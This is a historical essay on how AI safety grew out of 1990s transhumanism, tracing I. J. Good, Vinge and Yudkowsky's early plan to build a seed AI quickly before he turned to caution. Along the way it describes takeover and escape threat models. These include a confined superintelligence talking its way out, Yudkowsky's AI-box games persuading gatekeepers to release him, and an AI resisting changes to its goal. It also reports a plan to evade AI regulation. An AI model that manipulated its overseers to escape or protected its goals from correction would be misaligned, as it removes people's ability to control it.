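# The pro-AGI and transhumanist origins of the AI safety movement

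## The transhumanist circles of the 1990s and the question about them

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm, including causing human extinction. The first people to organise around that aim came largely from transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits of lifespan, health and intelligence. They wanted superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and some of them wanted it as fast as possible. Thirty years later, people from these circles hold very different positions. Some call for a halt to the development of superintelligence, though not of all AI, until certain conditions are met. Others run AI laboratories. One early funder now counts safety advocates among the enemies of progress.

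Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) points out that these values may belong to one person, an institution or humanity as a whole, so an aligned system may not be good for everyone.

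### Max More and the Extropians

The biologist Julian Huxley used the word "transhumanism" in 1957, but he did not build a philosophy on it. The movement dates from the late 1980s. Max More, a philosopher from Bristol who had moved to Los Angeles for his doctorate, started the magazine *Extropy* with Tom Bell in 1988. Bell coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, for a system's intelligence, order, vitality and capacity to improve. In 1990, as More recalls in *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, he defined transhumanism as a family of philosophies of life that seek to continue and accelerate the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form.

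More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute. *The Principles of Extropy*, by Cordeiro, who served as one of the Institute's directors, gives the year as 1990, while Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005) gives 1992. The group's email list opened in 1991. Bostrom thinks it may have mattered more than the Institute's conferences, since many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the list in the mid-1990s.

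The Extropians had about 360 paid-up members and another 500 or so readers of the list when McClellan (1995) described them in *The Tomorrow People*, an article for the British newspaper the *Observer*. The Institute was an upstairs room in More's apartment. McClellan met programmers, philosophy graduates and researchers who talked about copying their minds into computers, sending molecule-sized robots to clean their arteries, and having their brains frozen at death in the hope of later revival. Their politics leaned strongly libertarian. More wanted to address pollution by turning the oceans and the air into private property, so that owners would have a reason to look after them. McClellan found much of this comic, but he added that scientists in respectable American laboratories were discussing the same ideas.

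More set out what the group stood for in *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised several times. The 1998 version has seven headings: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking (More, 1998). Under these headings, More endorsed an indefinite lifespan, the enhancement of mind and body, and migration into space, and expressed a deep distrust of central control by experts. An earlier version had "spontaneous order", meaning decentralised and voluntary coordination, in place of "open society". AI had no special place in these principles. More listed it tenth of fifteen technologies that he expected to transform human life, and put molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) last.

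More discussed danger only briefly in the document. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", and two sentences later he favoured "surging ahead". He did not explain what to do when the two conflict.

Nick Bostrom, a young Swedish philosopher, pressed him on that case. In an exchange on the list about the history of transhumanism and extropy, Bostrom (1997) withdrew an earlier remark that extropianism was transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, the doctrine that markets can replace the state. He then asked whether an Extropian could believe that only a worldwide dictatorship was likely to prevent a nanotechnological disaster from ending life on Earth. More (1997) answered that an Extropian could not advocate dictatorship under anything like normal assumptions. But he said that someone who really held that belief, put survival first, and did not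 expect the dictatorship to end extropian goals for ever could support it for a time while looking for something better. He doubted that anyone on the list thought dictatorship was the only way, or even a workable one.

The exchange was an early, small version of the later argument over a halt. More said that the threat had to be real and the coercion had to work, and he believed neither condition was met. He did not say that liberty or progress outweighs extinction. A reader of the list who came to believe both conditions were met could have drawn a different conclusion from the same principles.

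It is hard to establish how common such worries were in the early years. More recalls that the first discussions stressed the positive, because members had to persuade outsiders that these technologies were even plausible, and that interest in risk grew later. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, an early AI-risk organisation, found that subscribers had agreed to keep the list's early messages private. In *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he nevertheless credits the list with many ideas that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Ben Goertzel later developed in public.

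### Good's intelligence explosion

The central idea about AI in these circles was older than the circles. I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In 1965 he published an argument that runs as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
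3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones again.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind, so the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

Good added a condition to the last step, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". With this wording, the builders would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, which would already have to be willing to help.

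The step from better machines to an intelligence explosion is the most open to doubt. It requires design skill to grow faster with each generation of machines than the difficulty of further improvement. If the difficulty grows faster, progress slows, though the machines may still become smarter than people.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends after his death, thinks that Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and believed that only better thinking could deal with them. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat also notes that writers who quote Good's argument usually leave out both the opening sentence and the proviso that the machine must be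 docile. The quotation in Bostrom's history of transhumanism, for example, stops just before that proviso.

Yet Good saw the danger before 1965 and kept returning to it. Muehlhauser quotes a 1959 paper in which Good wrote that the explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he called for an association to study the matter and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980. He also said nobody should rely on switching off the power, because the machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

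In 1998, aged 82, Good reversed himself. In a biographical note for an award, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, he wrote that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should read "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. These remarks fill only a few sentences of a longer account of his life. Nobody read the note out at the ceremony, and Barrat thinks probably only the assistant knew it existed. Good's reversal shows that a person could go from urging haste to expecting disaster by losing confidence in the people who would build the machine, without giving up the argument that had made him urge haste.

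### Vinge's forecast

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave this line of thought its usual name. In this literature, the Singularity is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the rapid change expected to follow. Yudkowsky later used "Singularitarian" for people who work to bring it about. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

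AI was only one of the routes he listed. Large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might become so closely linked to computers that the two together counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. He also described how the forecast could fail. If a single neuron computes far more than most researchers supposed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by ten orders of magnitude. Engineers might then be unable to automate the design work needed for further growth, and growth would level off.

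Most of the essay is about whether anybody could prevent the Singularity or live through it, and Vinge is pessimistic about both. He argued that a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought confinement would fail too. Eric Drexler, the engineer whose 1986 book *Engines of Creation* had made nanotechnology a transhumanist hope, had argued that people could lock up a superhuman machine and safely study its results. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, they would come up with "helpful advice" that set them free. He did not expect rules built into the machine's mind to work either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than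 its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour them.

He wrote that human extinction was one possible result, and not necessarily the most frightening. He also imagined minds much like ours kept as components in larger systems. In the same essay, he described the best outcome people could hope for, in which they would become their own successors, see those who stayed unaltered treated kindly, and live as long as the universe can be made to last. He called himself a technological optimist but said he would rather view these events from a thousand years away.

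Vinge had hoped that improving human minds would be safer than building artificial ones. He ended up unsure, because humans have a long evolutionary history of deadly competition and a mind built from scratch might be gentler. He was sure only that improving human minds might give people more options. He thought people still had a chance to set good starting conditions for an event that nobody could stop.

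Vinge's argument depends heavily on that last premise, but he did little to support it. The premise is a political claim that rivals cannot bind one another, and the only ban he cited came from a novel, Frank Herbert's *Dune*. Anyone who accepts it will think a halt useless and will try to shape superintelligence instead. The roboticist Hans Moravec had gone further in 1988, in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. Moravec wrote that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but that a culture that does not grow quickly will eventually be destroyed by a virus, an asteroid or some other accident, so we have little choice but to rush ahead. According to More, the risk-minded transhumanists he knew held a similar view, favouring caution but believing that attempts to block progress would only increase the danger.

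### Older warnings and the first organisations

People outside these circles had warned about machines long before. Samuel Butler proposed in 1863 that humanity destroy every machine before machines became its masters. In 1951 Turing said that a thinking machine might think more intelligently than we do, and called this a "new danger" that could well cause anxiety (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, worried about the contradiction in wanting a machine to be both intelligent and subservient. All three saw the problem without relying on transhumanism, so it would be wrong to treat all of AI safety as a product of it.

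The transhumanist line led to the first organisations. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, thirty years after Good asked for an association. Burden et al. describe its mission as building safe advanced AI because of the enormous good such a system could do. Bostrom, who had helped start the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005.

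### Three claims and three questions

People now cite this history in a dispute over whether the AI safety field is hostile to technological progress as such. Critics, mostly technology investors and their allies, say it is. Defenders reply that the field's founders set out to build superintelligence and hoped to live for centuries with its help, so they can hardly have started as enemies of technology. Others accept this account of the origins but argue that money, jobs and status have since moved the field towards restriction, whatever its founders wanted.

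Origins alone cannot settle this. Good's 1998 note shows that a person's early hopes are a poor guide to his later ones, so each person or organisation has to be considered separately. Three questions show how they differ.

The question about the transhumanists of the 1990s is what they wanted built. A founder who wanted superintelligence by a certain date is evidence against the idea that the AI safety field was hostile to AI from the start. A founder who wanted only longer lives and better medicine is weaker evidence, because a person can want both and still fear AI.

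An argument that someone wrote down before any money arrived is poor evidence that incentives shifted their position. A change that followed a grant or a new job is better evidence, though the timing does not prove the cause. In some cases, the position may hardly have changed while the technology came closer.

Whether people from these circles are anti-progress depends partly on the conditions under which they would now accept building superintelligence. People who can name conditions that somebody could meet want it built later or differently. If no condition would satisfy them, they oppose superintelligence outright, and the anti-progress charge is accurate at least for that technology, whatever they hoped for in the 1990s.

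## Yudkowsky's plan to build superintelligence by 2010

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in September 1979, decided as a teenager to spend his life bringing about the Singularity, which Vinge thought nobody could stop. He had borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library and read that the world would one day pass beyond human understanding. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled that he first thought Vinge was right, and then thought, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life."

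Over the next five years, Yudkowsky wrote about his goals and how he planned to achieve them. He later disowned most of this work. He wrote much of it before he had an organisation or a salary, though by 2000 he was hoping for donors.

### The interim meaning of life

On 18 November 1996, aged 17, Yudkowsky published an essay called "Staring into the Singularity". In *Sites*, a short message to the Extropians' email list, Yudkowsky (1996) described it as an attempt to show how incomprehensible minds smarter than ours would be. It included an "Interim Meaning Of Life", which was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The message is better evidence of his views in 1996 than the essay, because he kept revising the essay. In a comment under *timeline of major eliezer yudkowsky publications* on the discussion site LessWrong, one reader said the earliest copy they could find dated from 2000.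 AI was not yet Yudkowsky's only interest, as he also used the 1996 message to announce a guide to raising human intelligence with existing technology.

The essay argues that AIs could make computers faster at an accelerating rate. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of research. If AIs as capable as people take over the research, they will run twice as fast after two years. They will then do two years of work in one calendar year, so the next doubling will take one year, and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + ... adds up to four years, by which time the speed has grown without limit. The argument assumes that research depends only on how fast the researchers think, but a chip factory takes calendar time to build, however quick its designers are. Yudkowsky's later plans relied more on an AI improving its own software.

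Yudkowsky explained in December 1996 that the meaning of life was "interim" because he did not know the real one and expected a superintelligence to find it. He was writing in a discussion that someone had titled "Singularity-worship". One critic thought intelligence might level off rather than keep rising. Another message quotes a complaint that Yudkowsky was treating important open questions as settled.

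In his reply, Yudkowsky argued that superintelligences would be ethical without anyone making them so. He reasoned that people pursue most goals for the sake of other goals, as when someone crosses a room to get a tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in desires that come from evolution or upbringing and have no justification. A mind far more intelligent than ours would question all its goals and look for one that justified itself. If such a goal exists, it is the same for every mind, so the superintelligence would adopt it. Until it found that goal, it would aim to find it, as Yudkowsky did. He concluded that fixed rules, such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, could backfire badly. He wrote that if human lives have objective meaning, superintelligences will know it, and that if human lives have none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether people "get ground up for spare atoms".

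Yudkowsky's case for haste depended on the assumption that a discovery about ethics could override the goals already built into the machine. He mentioned this weak point himself, in half a sentence, but gave no reason to believe the assumption. A machine might follow every step of his argument and still pursue the goals its makers had given it.

### Singularitarians as activists

Yudkowsky launched a mailing list for Singularitarians in March 1999, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The word already referred to people who believed that technological progress would cause a singularity. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000) redefined it as someone who thinks creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and "who works to that end".

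He also required that a Singularitarian want the Singularity for everyone. Singularitarians could expect to become gods if they believed that everybody else could too, or even expect superintelligence to exterminate humanity if they accepted that it would kill them as well. Someone who wanted to be the first mind copied into a computer and leave the rest of humanity behind did not qualify.

Yudkowsky wrote that 150,000 people die every day and that he was working to permanently end death, poverty, cruelty and every other evil. He traced the movement's origins to transhumanism and extropianism, and he shared their followers' contempt for people who try to hold technology back.

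### The plan step by step

On 1 January 2000 he released a much longer document. Yudkowsky (2000), in *SITE*, told the Extropians that, if work began soon, the target date was 2010. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Plan to Singularity*, preferred 2005. The goal was a seed AI, meaning an AI that starts below human level and redesigns itself until it surpasses people. The steps were roughly these:

1. Write Flare, a new programming language in which programs could carry notes about their own meaning. This was the easiest part, and it would attract volunteers and earn the project some credibility.
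2. Build Aicore, a general framework for AI, and give away its source code, as the makers of the Linux operating system had done. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complicated for any single project with a realistic budget.
3. Start an industry around Aicore. The selling point would be cheaper and more reliable software, because the AI would help programmers find mistakes. Companies would add modules for their own fields and so enlarge what the AI could do.
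4. Improve the AI's understanding of programs until it could translate any program into any language and rewrite its own code.
5. Combine the results in Elisson, the seed AI, probably through a central research project.
6. Run Elisson on the best hardware available, renting a supercomputer quietly for a few days if necessary, at a cost of perhaps two million dollars.

Yudkowsky took as his model Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had found new strategies in games and new designs for circuits. He regarded it as the only real attempt so far to build an artificial mind.

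Yudkowsky expected Elisson to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, so he wanted the institute running the project to have a small nanotechnology laboratory ready in its basement, with a microscope that can move single atoms, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. He guessed that a superintelligence with this equipment would need a few days to develop full nanotechnology. Tiny machines would then spread unnoticed until there were enough of them to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. The Singularity would be made public only after that.

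Yudkowsky allowed four years to start the industry and six for everything else. He thought $100,000 would be enough to begin and $300,000 would fund two developers for three years. He called all the development times wild guesses. Flare had half a megabyte of notes but no finished design, and the first version of Aicore was "simply an idea".

Yudkowsky soon changed the plan. In January 2001 he told the list to expect the Singularity around 2008, with a range that ran to 2020. He said this was mainly because he no longer pictured all of humanity pooling its computers and had worked out how to build the seed AI himself on a network of ordinary machines. Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked where he had written this up and where the funding and staffing plans were. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note to *The Plan to Singularity* calling much of it obsolete. He now thought that the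 AI industry might be unnecessary, that the work would probably not be open source, and that a private team would design the seed AI. He kept the old plan as a fallback in case that proved too hard.

### Silicon Valley and the regulators

Section 1.3 of the plan is about winning support. Yudkowsky wanted rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, programmers who believed in seed AI, and chief executives who were happy to use AI. He also wanted supercomputer owners who either believed in the project or looked the other way, and politicians who left it alone. He doubted this path was possible, because it would work only if nobody outside a small technology-loving minority heard of the Singularity, believed in it and told others.

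Later in the document he described a "Silicon Crusade" to convert Silicon Valley through magazines such as *Wired* and well-known spokesmen. Persuading the general public could come later, and if the project could reach the Singularity without it becoming a political issue, he thought perhaps it should. He ruled out lying, though. An introductory article could leave out the most shocking parts, but readers who went on to the full account should not feel that the article had deceived them.

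In Section 1.5, Yudkowsky wrote that Singularitarians should be ready to oppose attempts to regulate AI development, "or evade those regulations if they are successful". He thought a complete ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue. He considered lesser laws more plausible and thought some might force the project to move to Australia or China, so he advised keeping copies of all the work in several countries. In case of a full ban, he suggested preparing to let programmers contribute anonymously and in encrypted form, and wrote that the project might have to "go underground".

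Yudkowsky's position was nearly the opposite of supporting a halt to AI development or being hostile to technology. The same passages also make it hard to present the founders as models of openness, because he was willing to let a few people secretly make an irreversible change to everyone's life. He saw an ethical question in leaving out "the average guy", but called it somewhat moot, since everybody would find out eventually.

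### The race against nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he feared human extinction. He thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to cause it, above all through war. He thought AI was the best candidate for preventing this, so it had to be built before nanotechnology.

Yudkowsky set out his reasoning in Appendix A. He proposed judging an action by how far it changes the probabilities of different futures, weighted by how good those futures are. In his example, one action carries a 30% chance of nanotechnological war and a 50% chance of the Singularity, while another carries a 20% chance of war and a 45% chance of the Singularity. If the Singularity is worth 1, war 0 and every other future *x*, the actions are worth 0.50 + 0.20*x* and 0.45 + 0.35*x*, and the second is better whenever *x* is above one third. Yudkowsky had reason to put *x* low, because he thought life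 as we know it was unstable and would end when people either destroyed themselves or invented better minds, and he expected that without intervention they would destroy themselves.

He then estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He put nanotechnology at about 2010 or a little earlier, AI at 2020, and copying human minds into computers at 2040. He considered AI easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up, while copying minds was much harder to speed up. He set 2010 as the deadline for AI because he expected nanotechnology by about then, and he stated that it was not the most likely date for AI.

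Yudkowsky had little evidence for the deadline. He expected powerful organisations to rush into military uses of nanotechnology, shut out their rivals, and turn to blackmail or attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limits that helped the world get through the Cold War, and that nanotechnological weapons lack them. But he admitted that he could not picture in any detail how the world would descend into chaos, and that he had found no account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through. Neither the nanotechnology he feared nor a seed AI existed by 2010.

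Yudkowsky's case for building superintelligence was already an argument from existential risk. His first rule for choosing between futures was to avoid destroying the planet or losing permanently. He wrote that people could not "afford to be picky, at all" about the kind of Singularity they got. Someone who reasons this way and later decides that AI is the greater danger can come to want to stop AI without changing his values.

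In the *Principles*, under the heading "Nonsuppression", Yudkowsky rejected the obvious alternative of slowing down nanotechnology. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states or terrorists, and that politicians who looked into nanotechnology would soon want to regulate AI as well. Transhumanists disagreed about which technology was dangerous, so if each group attacked the one it feared, all of them would lose. He also thought nobody could know enough about the future to be trusted with such a decision.

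Yudkowsky had tried out the idea on the Extropians list in 1999 and met resistance. Den Otter, another list member, considered conscious AI one of the biggest dangers and wanted people to monitor the research and curb it "if necessary". When Yudkowsky replied that suppressing a dangerous technology only does more damage, den Otter called this defeatist and pointed out that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons. He added that curbs need not be government bans, and that a frightened public would probably lead to tighter security around AI projects, which would gain time. In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky accepted limits on the spread of dangerous technologies but still called it suicide to suppress their development. Limiting the spread of nanotechnology might have been enough too, and he did not explain why it would fail.

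The argument also needs an assumption about the safety of AI itself, though a weaker one than it first seems to need. Suppose people develop nanotechnology first. It kills them with probability *n*. If they survive, they later build superintelligence, which kills them with probability *L*, so their chance of surviving both is (1 − *n*)(1 − *L*). Suppose instead they hurry and build superintelligence first. It kills them with probability *E* and otherwise protects them from nanotechnology, so their chance of survival is 1 − *E*.

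If *E* and *L* are equal, haste is better for any *n* above zero, because people face the same risk from superintelligence either way and facing it early avoids the danger from nanotechnology. With *n* at 30% and the other two at 50%, haste raises the chance of survival from 35% to 50%. The argument can therefore hold even if AI is very dangerous, as long as waiting would not make it safer. But if the extra years of work brought *L* down to 10%, waiting would give a 63% chance of survival, and haste would be a mistake.

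Yudkowsky assumed that waiting would not help. He wrote in the *Principles*, "Delaying the issue would not alter the fundamental options facing the human species." This fits his 1996 reply, because if a superintelligence works out right and wrong for itself, its makers cannot improve the result by taking more care. Delay would then only do harm, because people would die of old age in the meantime. He mentioned that all four of his grandparents were alive and that he wanted them to stay alive. He even wrote that building a superintelligence might still be a goal worth sharing if it were certain to exterminate humanity, because dying to create something better was less pointless than dying of old age or in a war.

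### The founding of the Singularity Institute

*The Plan to Singularity* called for a nonprofit organisation to employ programmers, collect donations and pay for the final project. Yudkowsky was "extremely reluctant" to found it himself, because he wanted to work on the AI and thought other people had more talent for running things. He nevertheless founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. His ideas also reached people who would build AI elsewhere, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind.

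The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as it has called itself since 2013, now says it originally aimed to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Yet the mission in its tax filings for 2000 to 2006 already included the word "Friendly", MIRI's term for superintelligence designed to be reliably good for people. When MIRI became a tax-exempt charity, Yudkowsky sent a notice to the Foresight Institute, the nanotechnology organisation Drexler had helped found. The notice, Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, listed both seed AI and Friendly AI as subjects of MIRI's work.

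Timing explains part of the difference. An organisation normally files for a tax year after that year has ended, and by early 2001 Yudkowsky was working on Friendly AI. But the two aims also seemed compatible to people in the movement. In *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, a guide for newcomers, Worley wrote that Singularitarians wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". He thought the chance of disaster was high if anyone built a superintelligence with the knowledge of the day, but he expected the risk to fall within a few years, because the research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer. He said this was no reason for delay, and he asked readers who were frightened to work on safe versions of the technology and leave the project alone.

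On this view, the goal was to build a "Friendly" AI and to "accelerate" its development. These aims are compatible as long as safety work keeps up with capability work. If a team learns to build a seed AI before it learns to make one Friendly, it has to choose between speed and safety, and Worley offered no rule for choosing.

### Creating Friendly AI

On 15 June 2001 the Institute published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long technical work describing the design features and mental structure an AI would need to be benevolent. It also analysed how an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, and which differences depend on its designers' decisions. In 1996 Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to find the right goals whatever its makers did, but he now thought they had to design it to be benevolent.

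Yudkowsky still did not want a list of rules. He proposed that an AI should treat its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence of what they were trying to describe, and not as the final definition. The AI would then have a reason to let them correct their mistakes. In his April 2001 revision of the *Principles*, he wrote that Friendly AI was meant to equal or exceed human ability in moral philosophy, and that specifying one brand of altruism would not be enough. He had once been sure that superintelligent meant "super-ethical", and still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether such ethics would look like kindness to a human being.

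This change removed the main argument for haste. If design decisions affect whether a superintelligence is safe, then spending time on design can lower the risk. People would have to weigh the danger of nanotechnology arriving first against the danger of building an AI before they knew how to make it Friendly. Yudkowsky had not yet drawn that conclusion, and the April 2001 version of the *Principles* still said that humanity's best chance of survival lay in creating the Singularity "as fast as possible".

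## How the Singularity Institute turned from haste to caution

By the end of 2001, Yudkowsky had a reason to design superintelligence carefully, but he still planned to build it quickly. Over the next two years he gave up on building it quickly, though he still meant to build it. He explained the change in a series of 2008 essays, which refer to his younger self in the third person as "Eliezer1997" or "Eliezer2001". They are the fullest account of what happened, but he wrote them years later and admitted that he could not stand to reread his old writing.

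### Why speed had seemed safe

In 1996 Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence would look for a goal that justified itself and then adopt it. By 1997 he also had an argument for people who doubted that any such goal existed. He reconstructs it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008):

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some outcomes really are better than others, or it has none and every outcome is worth zero.
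2. If every outcome is worth zero, no choice matters. That case drops out of the calculation, and people can act as if life has meaning.
3. Philosophers have failed to find the meaning in 2,500 years, so the problem probably needs a superintelligence.
4. Building one is therefore the right thing to do, if anything is. Anyone who objects that it would wipe out humanity must think either that this would be right or that nothing is right, and in the second case the objection has no force.

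The arithmetic in step 2 is correct. If *p* is the probability that life has meaning, the advantage of building is *p* × (value of building − value of not building) + (1 − *p*) × 0, and the second term vanishes. But the formula does not show that building is better when life does have meaning. That would require any mind that worked out what is right to be bound to do it. It would also require whatever binds every possible mind to be what people mean by "right", an assumption Yudkowsky writes that he never noticed he was making.

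In 2000 Yudkowsky noticed a smaller problem, described in *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). Some people might prefer that an AI not kill them even if life is meaningless. Under his theory, if nothing is right, then respecting that preference isn't right either. But those people would have a reason to oppose his project and back one that spared them, and the conflict could ruin the project in the case where life does have meaning. He thought of Brian Atkins, who was paying for the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. Yudkowsky felt that someone who helps out of altruism should not come to regret it. He began to work out what morality to write into an AI as a fallback, in case it found none for itself.

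The fallback became Friendly AI, but at first it changed little. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008), Yudkowsky calls it a contingency plan. He still meant to start coding as soon as the Institute had enough money. He thinks this made it easier to avoid the main issue, because he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and repair the old plan each time.

### Why most goals lead to disaster

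According to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), a science-fiction story he was trying to write finally changed his mind. It involved a physical effect that forces a certain result to happen, and so forces the earlier events that lead to it. The effect has no mind. Neither does natural selection, yet both of them, like human intelligence, steer the future into a narrow range of outcomes. Yudkowsky called anything that does this an optimisation process. When he thought of AI in the same way, he saw the goal as a separate part that its makers could set to anything. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

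1. A planning machine needs a model that predicts the outcome of each action, and a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a score.
2. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores highest.
3. More intelligence means better predictions and a wider search for actions. Neither changes the scores.
4. A machine of any intelligence can therefore have almost any goal.
5. People need energy, food and space. Few of the possible scoring rules give any weight to leaving these for people, and a powerful machine with a different rule would use them for something else.

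Suppose a machine is scored by the number of paperclips in the world. If it studies moral philosophy, it learns what people call right and wrong and gets better at predicting what they will do. It may foresee that they will try to stop it from melting down their cities, and plan for their resistance. It still has no reason to make fewer paperclips. In 1996 Yudkowsky had expected that what a machine learnt about ethics would replace its goal.

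The machine would not want to change its scoring rule either. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He would refuse it because he does not want people to die, and a paperclip machine would likewise refuse a change that made it kind.

Yudkowsky now concluded that his own 1997 design would have wiped out humanity by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools, "computers without programs to run, stored energy without a use". Presumably an AI still looking for its real goal would collect whatever is useful for any goal, and keep collecting if it never found one.

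The argument shows that intelligence does not guarantee good goals, but not that disaster is likely, because builders do not pick a scoring rule at random. Roko, a commenter on the essay, objected that many minds, including his own, do not maximise a score, and that nobody has to build one that does. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not built that way but stood by his insight.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky gave a better reason to expect builders to fail. MIRI, as the Institute was by then called, was discussing its strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science; and Dario Amodei, a biophysicist who later co-founded the AI laboratory Anthropic. In the edited transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky describes an AI that makes people happy because it wants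 them to smile. When it becomes powerful enough to make smiles directly, it covers everything with tiny smiling faces.

Steinhardt and Amodei thought an AI that confused smiles with happiness would be too crude to achieve much. Yudkowsky answered that the AI "totally understood the difference" and that its programmers had misunderstood its goal, because smiles and happiness had gone together in every test. He pointed out that an AI can notice and correct a false belief when its predictions fail, but no observation can contradict a bad goal. Amodei suggested that many dangerous AIs might also fail to work. Yudkowsky replied that working was necessary for safety but not sufficient.

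Their disagreement depended partly on whether such faults would show up while AIs were still weak enough to correct. Yudkowsky said he would be much more hopeful if he expected a series of gradually worsening accidents, but he expected a sudden jump from below human intelligence to far above it.

### The decision to stop

The new argument made the old plan look suicidal. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dates this realisation to late 2002 and writes that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build a superintelligence. He says he should have followed the rule "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

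His earlier case for haste had rested on the danger that nanotechnology would arrive first. He could still believe in that danger and reach the opposite conclusion. If the risk from nanotechnology stays at 30%, as in the earlier comparison, but the risk from a hastily built superintelligence is 95%, haste leaves a 5% chance of survival. Waiting is then better if further work lowers the later risk from superintelligence below about 93%. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that someone who thinks haste is nearly certain to be fatal can prefer waiting even if they expect safety research to reduce the risk only slightly.

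The calculation leaves out rival builders. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, pointed this out in a comment on the essay. He thought making an AI Friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so a team that insisted on safety first would probably lose the race. He also doubted that anyone could solve the safety problem without a concrete AI design to work on. Another commenter replied that there is no point in winning the race with an AI that kills everyone. That is a good reason for a team not to launch an unsafe AI, but it does not stop a less careful team from launching one.

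Yudkowsky also writes that he lost status among AGI researchers by admitting he was not ready to write code, since they respected people with a program or at least a company. His account is the only evidence for this, but if it is right, researchers in his field gained status by moving fast in 2002, and he turned cautious despite that.

### How well his dates fit the records

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky warns that he is not sure in what order the events happened, "let alone what year". One reader commented that most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and recalled feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* appeared in late 2000 or early 2001. Those dates are slightly too early, as the first public version came out in April 2001.

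The dates in the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* are consistent with Yudkowsky changing his mind in late 2002. In July 2001 the Institute formally began work on Flare, the programming language from the old plan, which fits his memory that he was still in a hurry. In April 2002 he told SL4, his mailing list on superintelligence, about a draft of the paper he remembers finishing before he changed his mind. The Institute cancelled Flare in 2003.

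But he was worried about unsafe AI before then. In March and July 2002 he played an AI locked in a computer, with a volunteer as the gatekeeper who could let it out, and both times he persuaded the gatekeeper to release him. He seems to have known by then that a superintelligence could be dangerous, but to have realised only later that his own design would be.

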